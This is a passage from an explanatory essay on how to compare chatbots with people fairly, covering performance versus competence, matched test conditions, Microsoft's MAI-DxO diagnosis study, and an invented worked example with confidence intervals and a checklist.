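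A new result is not necessarily creative, however. If a calculator multiplies two random twenty-digit numbers, the result is almost certainly not in any book, but we don't call the calculator creative, because it follows a method that people already knew would work. Nobody had a method for the invariant subspace problem, and several excellent mathematicians had tried and failed to find one.

This result is strong evidence against the view that language models can only retrieve and rearrange what people have already worked out. It is weaker evidence about the chatbots most people use, because Anthropic's model was internal and the success came in mathematics, where a computer can check every step. The library comparison may still fit much everyday use, such as asking for a recipe or the rules of a card game. The result also tells us little about how a chatbot compares with the average person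 on ordinary tasks, since hardly any human could have solved this problem, with or without a library.

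## Testing people and chatbots under equal conditions

A comparison on ordinary tasks can still mislead if people and chatbots take the test under different rules. If people get ten minutes and no notes, while a chatbot gets web search and five attempts, the gap between their scores partly reflects the rules. Anyone who tests the claim has to decide what each side may do and publish those decisions with the result.

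### Performance and competence

Competence is what a person, animal or machine can do in principle, while performance is what it does in a particular test. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction. An English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the word "swam", so the slip is a failure of performance, not competence.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains the idea with research on infants. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But in psychologists' experiments, babies stared longer at an object that floated without support than at one resting on a surface, apparently because they expected the floating object to fall. They may drop their toys only because they can't yet control their hands well.

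Sometimes a subject still fails after researchers remove an obstacle. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tract is the wrong shape. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. That failure is much better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak.

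Firestone describes three ways to remove such obstacles when comparing people with programs that recognize images:

- **Give the machine a human limit.** Changes too small for people to see can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. One team passed the pictures through a model of the human retina first. The changes that still fooled the programs also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly.
- **Give people a machine's limit.** A program labeled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which seemed bizarre until researchers considered that it had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to pick from such a list chose the program's label more often than chance would predict.
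- **Adapt the task to each side.** People can recognize an object from a small piece of a picture, but below a certain size their accuracy collapses. Programs declined gradually on the same pieces. However, researchers had selected those pieces to suit people, and on pieces selected to suit the programs, the programs' accuracy collapsed too.

Neither eyesight nor the answer options could explain one difference between people and the programs. People find it trivial to judge whether two shapes are the same, but nine networks did no better than chance, or barely better. All of these programs are much older than current chatbots, so the results don't describe chatbots, but a tester can use the same method on them.

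Andrew Lampinen's 2024 study compared language models with people under more equal conditions, using nested sentences such as "The report that the lawyers whom the judge trusts wrote is long." The reader has to remember that "is" belongs to "report". Earlier research had suggested that people handle such sentences more reliably than models do, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. When Lampinen gave the models similar guidance, the earlier conclusion no longer held. Ying and colleagues cite the study to show that conditions need to be matched carefully.

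A chatbot's defender can also misuse the distinction by blaming every failure on the wording of the question. Such an excuse is worth accepting only if someone can remove the obstacle blamed for the failure and doing so changes the result. The same standard applies to people who say they were tired or confused. High scores need scrutiny too, because a test-taker can do well on a contaminated test without having the competence it is meant to measure.

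Whether to test a chatbot's competence or its performance under ordinary conditions depends on the claim. A chatbot that solves a problem only when an expert phrases the request has some competence, but an ordinary user won't benefit much from it. A claim about the product people use is mostly about performance under ordinary conditions.

### What to fix before the test

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI system. Firestone points out that identical conditions are not always fair. Researchers studying how different species respond to rewards give rodents water, children stickers and adults money, because money would not reward a rodent. A sensible compromise is to start with identical conditions, change them only when people or the AI system could not otherwise take the test properly, and report each change.

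People in a study usually get an explanation and a practice question, and the chatbot should get the same text and examples. The tester should also use separate practice questions to settle on the chatbot's instructions before using the real ones. Trying twenty wordings on the real questions and reporting the best score would be like letting a student resit an exam until the grade was good enough.

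A chatbot may finish in minutes a test that takes a person two hours, so a shared time limit restricts only the people. If the aim is to find out what people can do, the limit should be long enough for nearly everyone to finish. Speed can be reported separately. Burnell and colleagues note that it has practical value, since a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

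The number of attempts can change a score even more than time does. Suppose a chatbot has a 30% chance of solving a problem. If it makes ten independent attempts and the tester gives credit for any success, its score rises to 97%, because 1 − 0.7^10 = 0.97. A person given one attempt doesn't get this advantage, and a user who doesn't know the answer couldn't tell which of the ten attempts was right. If the chatbot itself makes ten attempts and submits one, that counts as a single attempt, though it uses more computation. Testers still need repeated runs because results vary, but the score should be the average.

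Burnell and colleagues admit that testing a chatbot together with its tools has a drawback, because it is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Testing in two rounds solves most of this problem. In a closed-book round, neither side can look anything up. In an open-book round, people have a search engine and a calculator, and the chatbot has its own tools.

The format of the questions and answers can favor either side. If a chatbot can't accept images and works from written descriptions, some of the people should work from the descriptions too, so that the tester can see how much the descriptions help. A strict answer format can hide an ability. For example, a scoring program that accepts only "Paris" would mark "Paris, France" wrong, even though the chatbot knows the capital. Hu and Frank (2024), cited by Ying and colleagues, found that such extra demands can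 mask what models can do.

People also need a reason to try. Ying and colleagues paid their participants $15 an hour, a decent rate, but it rewards a careless answer as much as a careful one. A small bonus for each correct answer would help. The economics blogger Jason Collins gives an example of a weak human benchmark in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024). Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions good or very good, but only 22% of physicians' answers. The physicians had been replying to strangers on Reddit, probably in their spare time, and might have written better answers for a patient in their office.

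The opposite mistake is to judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence, a habit that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation." Critics who fault a chatbot for a careless error sometimes assume that people would not have made it. Giving real people the same question and a reason to concentrate corrects both mistakes.

Chatbots sometimes refuse to answer, and people leave questions blank. Both should count as wrong in a test of a product. The tester can also report a score that excludes refused questions, since refusals alone changed Claude Fable 5's GPQA score by 38 points.

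Finally, the tester should report the chatbot's effort setting and what each run cost.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

A medical study that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2026 shows how several of these choices affect a result. They tested MAI-DxO, software that directs a language model through a diagnosis. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the software uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive.

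An earlier version of the study, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explains the procedure:

1. The physician or AI system gets a summary of the case, usually two or three sentences long.
2. It asks questions or orders tests. A separate language model with access to the full case file reveals only the findings requested.
3. It commits to one diagnosis.
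4. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the right answer.

In the second step, the researchers' program at first replied "Not Available" when the file contained no result for a test, which hinted that the test was irrelevant. The researchers changed the program to invent a realistic result consistent with the case. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. *SDBench*, the benchmark's current page, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the same basic arrangement, so people and AI systems get their information from the same source and are scored by the same rule.

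Physicians scored much higher when they could use reference materials. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the AI system MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 22% from memory and 36% with textbooks and online references, which cut the system's lead from 61 points to 47. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%, a lead of 33 points.

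The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the 21 physicians in the 2025 version of the study, all generalists, could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues. They scored 20%, and the most accurate version of MAI-DxO scored about 85%. The 2026 comparison is a better guide to how doctors do at work, where they can look things up.

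MAI-DxO simulates a panel of five doctors, while each physician worked alone, but this difference had little effect on the result. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the panel and 79.9% with the standard version of it, outscoring the physicians by a wide margin either way. For o3, the panel mainly reduced the estimated cost of visits and tests, from $7,850 to $2,397 per case. It improved other models' scores more, by 11 points on average.

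The higher spending doesn't explain the models' lead either. Physicians' visits and tests cost an estimated $2,963 per case. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 49.3% at $2,745 per case, more than twice the physicians' accuracy.

The physicians still couldn't refer very unusual cases to a specialist, as a generalist normally can, and Microsoft did not compare its system with specialist teams. The cases were also simulations, so the study doesn't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which patients will talk to the system and physicians will independently assess the same patients.

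Physicians don't represent the average person, because they have years of training in this task. MAI-DxO would probably beat the average adult by an even wider margin, but mostly because the adult lacks medical training. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI is smarter than the average person.

### A complete comparison

The following invented example tests the claim itself. Before collecting any data, the tester publishes this sentence:

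"On March 1, 2027, the free version of chatbot X, at its default setting and without tools, outscores more than half of US adults on a new test that weights eight abilities equally."

The tester writes two sets of questions that have never been online and tries them on a separate group of adults. This pilot helps the tester remove ambiguous questions and make the sets equally difficult. Each set has eight parts worth 15 points each, for a maximum of 120. Both sets include easy and hard questions.

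The tester then invites 1,000 adults drawn at random from the US population. 400 of them complete both rounds, answering one set from memory and the other with tools.

| Condition | People | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | One page, plus two examples for each ability | The same text and examples |
| Time | Up to 2.5 hours per round | No limit, but the tester records the time |
| Attempts | One per round | 20 runs per round, each in a new conversation; the average counts |
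| Closed-book round | Supervised, with no phone or notes | Web search, code and memories from other conversations off |
| Open-book round | Search engine without AI answers, calculator and notes | All tools in the free version on |
| Format | Text and pictures on a screen | The same text and picture files |
| Motivation | $15 an hour, plus 10 cents per point | Not applicable |
| No answer | Counts as wrong | Refusals count as wrong |

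Paying 400 people for five hours costs $30,000, and the bonuses add at most $9,600. This is a lot for a blogger but little for an AI company.

The memory questions have to be adjusted for chatbots. People see a list of facts at the start and have to recall it at the end, about two hours later. A two-hour wait would not make recall any harder for a chatbot, so the tester gives it the list at the start of a conversation and asks all the other questions before asking for the list. Both then have to recall the facts after the same amount of other material.

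In the closed-book round, the chatbot outscores an average of 312 of the 400 people, or 78%, over 20 runs. It outscores 289 in its weakest run and 331 in its strongest. Reporting only the strongest run would have raised the result to 83%.

The 400 people are a sample, so the share among all US adults could be somewhat higher or lower. If p is the share in the sample and n is the number of people, a common approximation for the 95% interval is:

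p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The calculation for 312 people out of 400 is:

1. p = 312 / 400 = 0.78.
2. p(1 − p) / n = 0.78 × 0.22 / 400 = 0.000429.
3. The square root is 0.0207, and 1.96 times that is 0.041.
4. The interval runs from 0.78 − 0.041 to 0.78 + 0.041, or from about 74% to 82%.

If the tester repeated the study many times with new random samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true share.

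With only 30 people, the chatbot might outscore 23 of them, or 77%. That is almost the same estimate, but the interval would run from about 62% to 92%, so the chatbot could be modestly ahead of the average person or ahead of nearly everyone. Other formulas are more accurate for samples this small, but the interval would still be very wide.

**Which result would refute the claim.** The claim says that the chatbot outscores more than half of adults, so the tester checks whether the whole interval lies above or below 50%. The formula gives these limits, which the tester publishes in advance:

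| People outscored, of 400 | People outscored, of 30 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 220 or more | 21 or more | The result supports the claim |
| 181 to 219 | 10 to 20 | The result doesn't settle it |
| 180 or fewer | 9 or fewer | The result refutes the claim |

A score of 312 is well inside the range that supports the claim. In the small study, the result would have been inconclusive even if a chatbot had outscored 20 of the 30 people.

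The formula for the interval accounts only for chance in which people were drawn from everyone who would agree to take part. Here 600 of the 1,000 invited adults never finished. The share of all invited adults the chatbot would beat could therefore be anywhere from 31%, if it would have beaten none of those 600, to 91%, if it would have beaten all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but an estimate based on volunteers can be off by far more than four points. The tester should compare the participants' age and education with census figures and offer a shorter version of the test to the people who declined.

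The result also depends partly on luck in the choice of questions. To estimate how much, the tester can have a computer randomly draw 15 points' worth of questions for each ability from the existing set, allowing repeats, and count again how many people the chatbot outscores. After a thousand draws, the range containing the middle 95% of results shows how much the 78% depends on the particular questions.

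**The ability profile.** The total needs a table beside it that shows the share of people the chatbot outscored on each ability.

| Ability | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 96% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 91% | 73% |
| Understanding a text | 88% | 86% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 74% | 72% |
| Understanding other people's intentions | 69% | 68% |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 58% | 57% |
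| Interpreting pictures | 46% | 45% |
| Remembering earlier material | 21% | 19% |
| Total score | 78% | 66% |

With tools, people catch up most in knowledge and mathematics. The chatbot's total score is still higher than most people's, but the share it outscores falls to 66%, with an interval from about 61% to 71%.

The same data that support the published claim would also refute the stronger claim that the chatbot is better than the average person at all eight abilities. The chatbot remembers earlier material better than only 21% of people, and the interval from 17% to 25% is far below half. On pictures, the interval runs from 41% to 51%, so the study doesn't settle whether the chatbot or the average person is better.

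With eight separate results, at least one is more likely to be misleading by chance. If each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the eight misses is 34%. Replacing 1.96 with 2.73 in the formula lowers that chance to about 5%. The interval for the unfamiliar game then runs from 51% to 65%, so the chatbot is still narrowly ahead.

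The tester can now say that this version of chatbot X outscored about 78% of the adults on this test when both worked from memory, and about 66% when both had tools. To call the chatbot "smarter", the tester would also have to argue that the test measures the same abilities in a chatbot as in a person, which a larger sample can't establish.

### A checklist for someone else's comparison

A result may be correct even if some of these questions have no answer, but each gap is a reason to trust it less.

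- Did the testers publish the claim, the scoring rule and the result that would refute it before the test?
- Which version of the chatbot did they use, at which setting, and what did a run cost?
- Who were the people, how many did the testers invite, and how many finished?
- Did both sides get the same instructions, examples and tools, and did the testers explain any differences?
- Did people have enough time and a reason to try?
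- Is the chatbot's score an average over several runs or its best run?
- Could the chatbot have met the questions or answers in training?
- How did the testers count refusals and blank answers?
- Does the interval around the main figure stay on one side of 50%?
- Did they publish a result for every ability, including the ones on which the chatbot lost?
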